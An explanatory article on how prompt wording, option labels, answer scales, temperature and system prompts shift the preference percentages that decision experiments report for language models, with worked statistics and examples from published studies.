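# How prompt wording affects the measured preferences of language models

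## What a percentage from a model decision experiment measures

A large language model is a program that responds to text by generating more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies increasingly let these models act for people, for instance by negotiating or dividing up money, and researchers want to know what the models choose when a task leaves the choice open. To find out, researchers usually run a decision experiment, in which they give a model the same kind of choice many times, count the answers and report a percentage. They often describe such percentages as the model's preferences. "Preference" here can mean just a regularity in the model's choices, without implying that the model wants anything.

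These percentages are used to support larger claims. A model that accepts poor terms from other AI systems more readily than from people raises a safety concern wherever AI agents deal with one another. If it treats two applicants differently because of their names, it is biased. A model's choices also bear on the newer question of whether AI systems have a welfare that matters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included a welfare assessment in the system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Sonnet 5, with findings on the model's sentiment towards its own circumstances. One way to gather such evidence is to offer a model changes to its circumstances and count how many it accepts.

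Many decision experiments test only one wording of a question. The conclusions we can draw from the resulting percentage depend on what it would have been with a different wording.

### A budget proposal, taken apart

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model treats an offer differently when the offer comes from an AI. The researcher writes this text:

> You run one half of a joint project. PROPOSER suggests a split of the project's budget of TOTAL: your half gets SHARE and the other half gets the rest. If you accept, the split takes effect. If you reject it, neither half gets any money. Answer with one word, ACCEPT or REJECT.

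The words in capitals are placeholders. A script always replaces TOTAL with $10,000 and SHARE with $3,000. It replaces PROPOSER with "A human manager" in half of the runs and "An AI agent" in the other half.

| Part | What it is | In the budget experiment |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the question | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Proposal template | Fixed text that puts an offer to the model | The paragraph above |
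| Slots | Gaps in the template for the details of each case | PROPOSER, TOTAL, SHARE |
| Condition | One setting of the factor that the researcher varies on purpose | Human proposer, or AI proposer |
| Answer format | The form the reply must take | One word, ACCEPT or REJECT |
| Temperature | A setting for how much chance enters the choice of each token | 1.0 |
| Runs | Repeated calls with the same text, each in a fresh conversation | 200 in each condition |

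Published experiments are much like the budget experiment. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000 and described each player as a human or an AI. They used one wording for each combination and ran it 50 times, each time in a fresh context. The system prompt only specified the answer format. When the model received the offer, they asked for the lowest share it would accept, whereas the budget experiment asks for a yes or a no.

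The answer format needs more care than it usually gets, because some replies will not fit it. If 124 of 200 replies are acceptances and six are refusals to answer or essays, dropping those six raises the acceptance rate from 62% to 63.9%. Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers whose amounts did not add up, which is a normal choice, but it makes the percentage a rate among usable answers, not all replies.

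Temperature also affects the percentage. Suppose the model gives ACCEPT a probability of 62% and REJECT 38%. At temperature 1.0, repeated runs will show roughly that mix. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token, so it accepts in all 200 of 200 runs and the researcher reports 100%. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the uncertainty is still in the model, but the setting hides it. Lin (2025) adds in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that the setting with the most repeatable answers may be the least representative of ordinary use.

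### From answers to a rate

Score each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0. With a human proposer the model accepts 124 times in 200 runs, and the mean score is the absolute rate for that condition:

124 / 200 = 0.62, or 62%

Another batch of 200 runs would give a slightly different number, perhaps 59% or 66%. The standard error measures the typical size of that wobble. For a yes-or-no answer it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n the number of runs:

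√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 62% plus or minus 6.7 points, or about 55.3% to 68.7%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation for model evaluations generally, and recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

Suppose the model accepts 100 of 200 proposals, or 50%, when the proposer is an AI. The difference between the two conditions is then 12 percentage points. Both rates have sampling error, so the interval around their difference, plus or minus 9.7 points, is wider than the interval around either rate.

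More runs narrow these intervals, but slowly, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice described in terms of either gains or losses and measured the gap between the two. In one setting, with 120 runs per frame, GPT-4.1 showed a gap of 61.7 points, with an interval of 52.2 to 69.9. A pooled comparison with 240 runs per frame gave 58.8 points, with an interval of 52.2 to 64.8. With twice the runs, the interval was narrower by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two.

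The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the researcher had filled SHARE with twenty different amounts and run each ten times, answers about the same amount would tend to agree, and the 200 runs would hold less information than 200 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compared the simple standard error with one that allows for such clusters, and on two popular benchmarks the corrected figure could be more than three times as large. Fresh runs of one prompt may well be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, but, as Lin argues, 1,000 completions are not 1,000 participants, and treating them as such produces intervals that are too narrow. The 62% describes one model, and the 200 runs don't measure how a population of models would answer.

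### Two rates behind one number

Every one of the 200 runs used the same sentences. The researcher could have written "offers" for "suggests", put REJECT before ACCEPT, or explained the consequences of refusal first. Write p(w) for the probability that the model accepts when the wording is w and all else stays the same, and call the wording that the researcher happened to choose w₀. The reported 62% might then estimate either of two quantities:

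- the exact-prompt rate, p(w₀), which is the acceptance rate for this text and no other;
- the wording-averaged rate, which is the mean of p(w) over all reasonable ways of putting the same proposal.

As an estimate of the wording-averaged rate, the 62% can be off for two reasons, and they add up:

reported rate − wording-averaged rate = (reported rate − p(w₀)) + (p(w₀) − wording-averaged rate)

The first bracket is sampling error, and the second is wording error, the distance between the chosen wording and the average one. The interval of plus or minus 6.7 points covers only sampling error, because its formula contains only p and n, and a researcher who has used one wording has no data on how wordings differ.

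Suppose ten reasonable wordings of the budget proposal have true acceptance rates of 62, 48, 55, 71, 66, 50, 58, 44, 69 and 57%, with a mean of 58%. A researcher who picks the first wording and runs it 200 times will typically get an interval like 55.3% to 68.7%, which happens to contain 58%. With 20,000 runs, the interval shrinks to about 61.3% to 62.7% and excludes the average across wordings. The extra runs give a very precise estimate of p(w₀), but the narrower interval creates false confidence if the researcher treats that estimate as the model's response to the proposal in general, because it is no more accurate for that purpose.

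Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had three language models judge 4,676 of these matches using five wordings of the judging prompt, and checked how often a 95% interval built from one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches only 78% of them contained that overall average. The choice of judge accounts for a good part of this failure, so the figure doesn't measure wording error alone. Still, as in the budget example, adding matches narrows the interval around the average for one judge and one wording.

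*When Stability Fails* (2026) provides evidence that separates the two errors more directly. Models were asked to pick out genes of interest from identical data. Two similar prompts led to different selections, even though each gave highly stable output across repeated runs. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis as well as phrasing, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in the instruction. Still, the stability of one prompt's output did not indicate that the other prompt would lead to a different selection.

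The practice of reporting only the variation between reruns extends well beyond academic papers. Messing notes that OpenAI calculates the intervals in its system cards by resampling a model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI warns that this can make the intervals "overly tight", and Messing advises treating such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

Wording error hardly matters in some of Messing's results. In a safety benchmark, the main effect of prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, although the combination of wording and judge model contributed another 12.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. But MMLU questions have right answers, and 94% of the responses in the safety benchmark counted as safe. Messing expects the gap between simple and corrected errors to grow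 as tasks become more subjective. Whether to take $3,000 out of $10,000 has no right answer, so the MMLU result is weak evidence that wording error is small for that question.

### Which rate a claim needs

Sometimes the exact-prompt rate is the right one to use. A company that will deploy a purchasing agent with a fixed system prompt and a fixed form for incoming offers needs to know how the model behaves with those texts. An average over other wordings would measure that less accurately.

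Most headline claims don't mention the prompt's wording. A reader will take "The model prefers human proposers" to hold for any normal phrasing of the offer. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models acting as proposers forgo a large share of the total payoff, and a larger share when the other player is human. They base this on averages such as a proposed share of 7.5% for GPT-5 mini, with a standard error of 0.43 points. That standard error treats the answers as independent draws and excludes any variation a second wording would have added. Araujo and Uhlig at first ran each combination 100 times, then settled on 50 because the answers varied so little. Such low variation is a sound reason to stop repeating a prompt, and would have been an equally good reason to spend the other 50 runs on a different wording.

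The statistical criticism predates language models. *The generalizability crisis* (2020) applies it to psychology, where researchers routinely account for differences between the people they test but seldom for differences between stimuli or tasks, even when they plainly intend their conclusions to cover other stimuli and tasks. Psychologists call one version of this mistake, treating a sample as if it were the whole, the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds it in studies that take one output per prompt and so mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt. A single-template design, which uses one wording for every case, has the opposite fault because it samples many outputs but only one prompt. Lin recommends narrowing claims based on such a design to the form "Under this exact wording, manipulation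 X affects output Y."

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, draws a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark and its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals are larger for the wider population, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly across that population. The report covers how questions are chosen and does not discuss how they are phrased, but the same reasoning applies to phrasing.

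Experimenters still have reasons to use a single template, most obviously cost. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which showed that benchmark scores depend on the prompt, estimated that running its full set of paraphrases on GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars. Cost matters less in a small decision experiment, because ten wordings with 20 runs each need as many calls as one wording with 200. Using ten wordings does take more work, since the experimenter has to write ten versions of the question that have the same meaning.

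A better reason to use a fixed template is that it keeps the rest of the prompt identical when the PROPOSER slot changes. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the prompt that has the model advise a human instead of playing for itself also adds an opening request for help with an economic problem. With both changes, the larger Llama model's proposed share fell from about 92% to about 20%, on their regression estimate for a $10 pie and an AI opponent. The design does not separate the effect of the new beneficiary from the effect of the new opening. A fixed template also lets other researchers put the same question to later models.

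A researcher can keep most of these advantages and still vary the wording. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) studied the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction by hand, with the same slots in each, and ran every version ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and setting. DeepSeek's and Claude's models stayed close to an even split throughout, while the share that Gemini kept varied greatly with subtle changes in the instruction. Running a single version 100 times could not have revealed this difference in sensitivity to wording.

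The average over wordings depends on which wordings are included. Messing had a fifth MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it broke off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. If Messing had kept it and scored the broken-off replies as wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

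## When two prompts ask the same question

Most decisions about which wordings to include are less clear-cut than Messing's. Researchers use "rewording" for anything from swapping a synonym to changing the task, so readers learn little from a report that rewording moved a rate by 30 points unless they know what changed.

The table applies seven kinds of change to the budget proposal.

| Kind of change | What differs | In the budget experiment |
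|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Words and sentence structure | "PROPOSER suggests dividing the project's budget of TOTAL, with SHARE for your half and the rest for the other half" |
| Option order and labels | The sequence of the answers, or the symbols that stand for them | "REJECT or ACCEPT", or "A" for accepting and "B" for rejecting |
| Answer scale | The range of permitted answers | "Answer from 1 (certain to reject) to 5 (certain to accept)" |
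| Framing | The description of the same outcomes | "The budget is already split so that your half gets SHARE. If you accept, the split stays in effect" |
| Persona or role | The character the model is to adopt | "You are a tough negotiator who runs one half of a joint project" |
| Deployment context | The larger task in which the choice comes up | The model is writing up a project meeting and has to fill in its half's reply to the proposal |
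| Instrument | The whole method of eliciting the preference | "What is the smallest share you would accept?" |

Paraphrasing a prompt and reordering its options both leave the question unchanged, but researchers have to handle them differently. They can cancel an order effect by running half of the calls in each order, but they can't balance paraphrases this way because nobody has a complete list of them. The line between a new scale and a new instrument is less clear. A rating of 4 out of 5 still indicates a leaning towards accepting the particular offer in the prompt, whereas an answer of "at least $4,000" applies to every possible offer.

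### What has to stay the same

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. Shared vocabulary doesn't reliably show whether two sentences are paraphrases. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but have no words in common. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice.

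For a decision experiment, sameness of meaning breaks down into four things that a person can check separately:

- The outcomes. Each answer must lead to the same result. If rejection now means that the two halves negotiate again, the model faces a different choice.
- The options. Adding "or propose another split" gives the model a way out that it did not have before.
- The information. Without TOTAL, $3,000 could be the whole budget or a hundredth of it. Calling the split "fair" adds a judgement.
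- The implied speaker and purpose, meaning who seems to be asking, whom they address and what for. "This is a test of your negotiating skill" leaves the money alone and changes what a good answer looks like.

Two prompts ask the same question if a careful person who had answered one would have no reason to answer the other differently. A model that answers two such prompts differently is inconsistent. If the prompts ask different questions, different answers may be reasonable.

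Paraphrases and changes of option order are meant to keep the question the same. A new scale changes the question by changing the options, a persona or deployment context changes it by changing the speaker and purpose, and a new instrument usually changes it in several ways. Whether framing changes the question is disputed, because framing keeps the outcomes fixed but may change what a reader can infer.

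A question and its negation can pass the test and still produce different acceptance rates. For example, YES to "Do you accept the split?" is equivalent to NO to "Do you reject the split?" PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models, unlike the human participants, leaned towards "no" even where the logically equivalent question called for "yes". Suppose such a lean lowers the rate of YES answers by 10 percentage points, and the model would otherwise accept 62% of the time. It then accepts the same offer in 52% of runs with the first question and 72% with the second.

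"Accept" and "do not reject" differ if the template reads "The split takes effect unless you reject it," because an essay, a refusal to answer or an empty reply then counts as consent. The original template did not specify what happens after such a reply. The outcomes of ACCEPT and REJECT are unchanged, but acceptance is now the default, and a reader could take that as a hint about which answer the writer expects.

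Whether polite wording changes the question depends on who is being polite. "Please answer with one word" is part of the researcher's instructions and gives the model no information about the offer. "PROPOSER would be very grateful if you accepted" describes the proposer, and it fails the test on information because a sensible negotiator might treat a courteous partner differently from a curt one. A researcher comparing human and AI proposers would have to leave that sentence out or include it in both conditions.

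### Existing plans and new plans

In practice, this test matters most for the status quo. Seth Wynes and colleagues at the University of Waterloo studied it experimentally in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). They covered 11 models and put each query to at least six of them, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). The experiment used 7,548 queries and 54,888 prompts on cars, recipes, home heating and public policy.

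The policy questions involved a trade-off between lower emissions and another good, such as biodiversity or consumer freedom, and each option was the status quo in one version. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) gives an example. In one version, the question is whether to implement a new policy that "will reduce emissions" although it "would harm a threatened species". In the other, it is whether to repeal a policy that "reduces emissions but also harms a threatened species". Answering yes to the first has the same result as answering no to the second, since the policy is in force either way.

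The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Учёные обнаружили у ИИ склонность держаться за статус-кво. Даже в климатических решениях* that the odds of a model recommending an option were 7.5 times higher when the prompt described it as the status quo. In one policy scenario, the models agreed to 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of percentages. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of not getting it, so 70% corresponds to odds of 0.70/0.30 ≈ 2.33 and 34% to odds of 0.34/0.66 ≈ 0.52. The ratio between these odds is about 4.5, while the ratio between the percentages is only about 2. Anthropocene Magazine describes the main result as "7.5 times more likely", which sounds like a ratio of percentages, but an odds ratio of 7.5 could come from rates of about 73% and 27%.

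The best evidence that the models are inconsistent is that they leaned towards the existing policy whether it helped or harmed the climate. A fixed view about climate policy cannot explain this pattern. Two users considering the same policy get opposite advice because only one of them already has it.

But the two versions don't contain the same information. If a policy exists, somebody chose it, people have probably adapted to it, and repealing it has drawbacks. The verbs also differ, since "will reduce" emissions is a forecast and "reduces" describes the policy's record. An adviser who trusts records more than forecasts would also favour existing policies in both directions, so the symmetry does not settle the question.

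A better test keeps the label but removes the information it conveys. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) did this by stating in the prompt that the labels were random and that switching was free. Several of the average effects of status-quo and default labels were then small, while the effects of advice stayed large. This fits the view that models treat "existing" as evidence about an option. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment used different models and items from the Waterloo study and, according to the paper's discussion section, the results do not rule out a framing effect.

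Omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action, could be mistaken for a preference for the status quo. *CogBias* (2026), a study of how to measure and reduce such biases in language models, treats the two separately. Most policy questions can't distinguish them, because keeping things as they are also means doing nothing. A question about a policy that lapses unless the government renews it would distinguish them, since keeping that policy takes action.

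The lean towards "no" is the other possible explanation. In the sample pair, a model that said no to everything would refuse both to implement the policy and to repeal it, so it would look perfectly conservative. The comparison of 70% with 34% avoids this problem. In both cases the models said yes or no to proceeding with a plan, so a fixed lean towards either word would affect both rates.

The result is hard to call a plain contradiction, because the two prompts give the model different information. Still, nothing in the prompt justifies 36 points of extra support for an arrangement because it is "already in place". Whether the extra support is justified matters little for measurement. When a researcher offers a model a series of changes to its circumstances and it accepts a third of them, that figure reflects both the model's view of each new arrangement and its response to change in general.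 Presenting the same arrangements as already in force would show how much of the figure is due to the model's response to change.

### When the words and the scale change together

Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) show in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* that a prompt change with several parts is hard to interpret. They gave six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) real tweets and passages from news articles, some of which used persuasion techniques such as slogans or loaded language. In the main prompt, they told the model it was a typical social media user and asked how likely it was to endorse the text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely).

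To check the effect of wording, they repeated the experiment with a second prompt. It asked to what extent the model, "as an average social media user", would support the content online, from 1 (strongly support) to 5 (strongly oppose). They reversed the second set of scores by subtracting each from 6, so high numbers meant approval in both sets. The mean absolute change between prompts was 1.052 points for tweets and 0.809 for news. About 71% of the tweet scores and 80% of the news scores changed by at most one point.

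Almost none of the shift was due to chance. The temperature was close to zero, and the standard deviation of a given message's scores across three random seeds averaged about 0.018. The prompts caused the shift, but they differ in at least three ways that could explain it.

The two prompts also differ in the direction of their scales, which can change the measured preference by itself. Suppose a model tends to answer "2" whatever the labels are. Under the first prompt, that answer means the model is unlikely to endorse the text. Under the second, it means the model supports the text, and the reversed score is 4. This two-point gap would be just as large if the wording of the question were identical in both prompts.

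The meaning of the scale also changed. Most people are extremely unlikely to endorse most of what they read online, but they aren't opposed to it. Someone with that attitude would answer 1 to the first prompt and 3, the neutral option, to the second, and the 3 would stay the same after reverse scoring. A consistent respondent would therefore produce another two-point gap. Researchers could attribute the remaining difference to wording in the narrow sense, such as substituting "average" for "typical", only after setting aside both effects.

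Asking each question again with its numbers reversed would begin to separate these causes. Antelmi and colleagues say they inverted the numbers deliberately to make the disturbance stronger. That suits a stress test, but it means that 1.052 is not an estimate of the effect of paraphrasing.

The mean absolute change of 1.052 also can't be compared directly with the effects of the personas in the same experiment. When the first sentence of the prompt made the user "right-leaning" instead of "typical", the estimated mean score for tweets with persuasion techniques rose from 2.10 to 3.43, or 1.33 points. Rises and falls cancel out in this difference between averages, but they add up in a mean absolute change. If half of the messages had gained a point and half had lost one, the mean absolute change would be 1 and the average would not have moved. Antelmi and colleagues say that their main patterns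 stayed broadly consistent under the second prompt, but they report only the size of the changes in score and don't compare the personas under that prompt.

### How researchers make paraphrases and check them

Writing versions of a prompt by hand gives the most control, but it is slow, and one writer's versions tend to share that writer's habits. Einwiller and colleagues wrote their ten instructions for the dictator game by hand. A script can make changes of format. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), used scripts to reverse the order of survey options or to add and remove an option, but rewrote questions by hand where the change affected the sentence itself.

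Language models can easily produce hundreds of paraphrases, but somebody then has to filter them. Mizrahi and colleagues generated their paraphrases with a model and had a person remove the faulty ones. A second model can do the filtering, but a verdict of only "same" or "different" is not much help. Wahle objects that such verdicts hide which features of a sentence preserve its meaning, and finds that even advanced models struggle to tell those features apart. Models that Wahle trained on specific types of paraphrase detected plagiarism from Wikipedia more accurately than people did (89.6% against 78.4%). However, recognising that one text derives from another is easier than confirming that two texts offer the same choice. To confirm that, the checker should compare the outcomes, options, information and speaker one at a time.

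A single paraphrase that drifts in meaning can distort the result. Suppose nine versions of the budget proposal produce acceptance rates between 55% and 65%, with a mean of 60%. The tenth leaves out the sentence about what happens after a rejection. The model may now treat rejection as a way to get a better offer, and it accepts only 20% of the time. The mean over all ten versions falls only to 56%, but the range grows from 10 points to 45. The researcher then reports that the model is extremely sensitive to wording, although most of the range comes from the missing condition.

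Small changes in meaning are harder to catch. Wahle points out that "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club was a nightclub. In the budget experiment, replacing "an AI agent" with "a chatbot" is the same sort of change, and it alters the factor the experiment tests. Paraphrasing the template before filling the PROPOSER slot avoids this. If a model rewrites the finished human and AI versions separately, it may have the human "suggest" and the AI "demand", and the conditions will then differ in verb as well as proposer.

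Filtering can also be too strict. A checker that accepts only near-copies of a prompt will make the model's preferences look more stable than they are. The worst filter would discard a paraphrase because the model answered it differently, since the experiment is meant to measure those answers.

### The same effects in people

Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers depend on how questions are worded, and models may simply have picked up this habit from people. Tjuatja and colleagues tested this on nine models, including several sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5. They started from questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans and built 2,578 pairs of original and modified questions. Some modifications tested for five known human biases. Others were misspellings, which earlier research had found don't change people's answers.

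One of the five biases is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a question contains. The original question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The modified one began "Wouldn't you agree" that the country was more united, and offered yes or no. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each version and counted how many more meant "more united" in the second. They then averaged these differences over all the question pairs for each bias.

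No model reproduced the human pattern across all five biases, and some shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Misspellings also affected every model's answers. Llama 2 70B came closest to human behaviour, but misspellings still changed its answers significantly for three of the five sets of questions. Compared with their base versions, chat models trained with human feedback were less affected by the wordings that sway people and more affected by misspellings.

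These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The comparison is also weakened by the researchers' assumption that the human pattern, which came from earlier studies with other questions, would carry over to theirs. Some of the pairs would also fail the sameness test. The phrase "Wouldn't you agree" reveals what the speaker thinks. One pair on voting contrasts a privilege that the state can limit with a fundamental right that nobody should forbid, and a careful person could say no to both. With pairs like these, whether a model matches the human pattern doesn't show whether it is irrational.

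Later work found that models share some human biases. Andersson, Timmons and colleagues, at the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin, found strong status quo bias in four experiments where large, nationally representative samples judged town layouts that favoured walking and cycling over driving. The models in the Waterloo study also leaned towards the status quo. In the moral dilemmas that PsyPost describes, models were more inclined than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people. The models exaggerated a human tendency in this case, but their lean towards "no" had no human counterpart in the same experiment.

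Acquiescence has turned up again. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) had models discuss 12 questions, on subjects from climate change to music, in dialogues of several steps. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of the discussion from three biases, one of which favours agreeing with the statement in the prompt whatever the question is. That is close to the opposite of a lean towards "no", but both findings may well be right because one comes from a dialogue about opinions and the other from a verdict on a dilemma. A researcher who wants to know which way a new wording will push the answers to a budget proposal can't infer this from the survey literature or another experiment with models, and has to test the paraphrases.

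## How far percentages move when the wording changes

Some researchers report the effect of rewording as a change in how often the model gives a particular answer, such as a fall in its acceptance rate from 62% to 55%. Others report the flip share, which is the percentage of questions on which the answer changed. If rewording 100 budget proposals makes the model accept 6 it had rejected and reject 5 it had accepted, the flip share is 11%, but the acceptance rate rises by only 1 point. The flip share sets only an upper limit on how far the rate moves.

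Some answers would flip even if the wording stayed the same. At temperatures above 0, two runs of the same prompt give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model accepts the offer. For p = 0.94, that is 11%. An experimenter has to rerun the original prompt unchanged to learn how many flips are due to chance.

### Moral dilemmas and the labels on the options

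Some of the largest shifts come from dilemmas about self-driving cars. Takemoto gave models scenarios in which a car's brakes fail and asked whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" was better. In each case, one group dies and another is spared. From many answers, Takemoto estimated how strongly models favour people over pets, the young over the old, and so on across nine dimensions.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and 50,000 dilemmas. Their results were almost identical to his. When they renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the dilemmas, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave an invalid answer, and its estimated preferences reversed on almost every dimension.

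A model that always chooses (B) should show no moral preferences. It seemed to have them because Takemoto's script distributed the groups unevenly between the two cases. In dilemmas about the number of people, choosing Case 1 favoured the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour saving more people 75% of the time.

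Oh and Demberg built a balanced set of dilemmas and measured how often four open-weight models changed their answers when the prompt changed. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, about 11% of answers changed when the dilemma had different separator marks around it, or when "Respond with one word only" was turned into a question. The same edits changed 22% to 69% of Llama 2 7B's answers. The temperature was 0.6, so chance alone could account for much of the 11%. Chance can't account for the effect of labels, because using "(A)" and "(B)" as labels changed 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers and exchanging the "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels changed 37%.

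One rewording changes the question by asking which case is better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving". A careful person might well answer the two versions differently. This rewording flipped 14% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, only slightly more than changing the separators did.

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models cannot be accepted. The evidence for this is very strong for Llama 2 7B but weaker for larger models. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed fairly consistent preferences on several dimensions once the dilemmas were balanced, and Oh and Demberg tested the rewordings only on open-weight models.

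### Opinion questions with three possible answers

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, asked five models 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each, a total of 1,200 questions per model. The models had to answer Yes, No or Neither. The same system prompt, used throughout, told each model to be a strict yes-or-no answerer. The temperature was 0, so chance played little part in the answers.

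For each question, Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated the share of paraphrases that received the most common answer. This share averaged about 90% or 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. A model could average 90% by giving the same answer to all five paraphrases of half the questions, and to four of the five paraphrases of the other half.

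High consistency is less impressive in a model that says yes to almost everything. If a model answers yes to 90% of questions and no to the rest, two unrelated answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This model's answers agree 88% of the time, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so its kappa is only 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. In the experiment, kappa between the original questions and their paraphrases was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three most consistent models, but only 0.31 for the other two. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B also agreed with each other 92.9% of the time, which is consistent with both leaning strongly towards one answer.

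Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable, because a paraphrase can change what is being asked. One original question asks whether higher education should be free for students. A paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", which grants for poorer students might achieve without making it free for everyone. Only one author checked the paraphrases. Alhetelah and Ahmad describe all five models as generally robust, which seems right for the three most consistent ones. Even these gave a minority answer to about one paraphrase in ten, though there was almost no randomness to explain this.

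### Offers to leave a conversation

Results varied much more in an experiment on whether models choose to leave conversations, but wording was only one of the causes. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models one of three ways to leave: calling a software tool, writing a particular string of characters, or answering an inserted question about whether they wished to continue. On real conversations between people and chatbots, three open-weight models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model, the method and the set of conversations.

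Some of these exits were mistakes. If a user had been asking for translations, the model sometimes treated the inserted question as more text to translate, and its output happened to contain the signal for leaving. Ensign and colleagues found errors of this kind in 1,852 (22%) of the 8,319 cases where Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards leaving. Removing these errors would lower a measured exit rate of 10% to 7.8%. The estimate comes from one model and applies only to the inserted question.

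A second, larger correction accounts for the transcripts containing replies by other models, which raised the exit rate by up to four times in a separate test. With both corrections, Ensign and colleagues estimate that the real rates are between 0.06% and 7%.

Ensign and colleagues also tried 11 rewordings of the tool, 11 of the string and 9 of the inserted question. They plot the results and describe the rates as varying substantially, but the text doesn't give the size of each shift. Most of these rewordings change what the model is offered. The original tool lets the model "switch to a new interaction", while the variants let it end the chat, disconnect from the user or terminate the current instance of the model. A model could reasonably accept one of these and decline another. They avoided "end the conversation" in their main experiments because they thought it might deter models from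 leaving, but "end this chat" raised the exit rate for some models and methods.

Rewording tended to change how often models left conversations, but it had little effect on the kinds of conversation they left. Switching methods did change which prompts led them to leave. This supports treating the choice of method as more than a difference in phrasing.

The clearest example of a shift without a change in meaning comes from reordering the options. On 59 neutral prompts, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left the conversation 59.15% of the time when the inserted question mentioned leaving first and 10.8% when it mentioned continuing first, a difference of 48 points. This model is unusual because it tends to leave every sort of conversation, while a larger model with the same post-training data does not. The effect of order also depends on the rest of the wording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the favoured position reversed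 when Ensign and colleagues shortened the list of reasons for leaving. A researcher therefore can't subtract a fixed amount to correct for order, and would have to balance the order separately for each wording.

### Changes to the system prompt

If a researcher changes the system prompt and the instruction together, their effects can hide each other. Suppose the budget proposal has these acceptance rates:

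| | Short system prompt | Long system prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Second wording | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 65% | 45% | |

The long system prompt lowers acceptance by 20 points, and the second wording raises it by 10. A researcher who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one would see a 10-point fall and miss the size of both effects. Testing every system prompt with every wording separates the two effects.

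Einwiller and colleagues ran the dictator game on eight models, combining each of their ten neutral instructions with each of eight system prompts. Four system prompts were empty or very short, and four were long ones from the commercial assistants DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short prompts mostly made little difference, except on Mixtral. DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts made several models markedly more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect.

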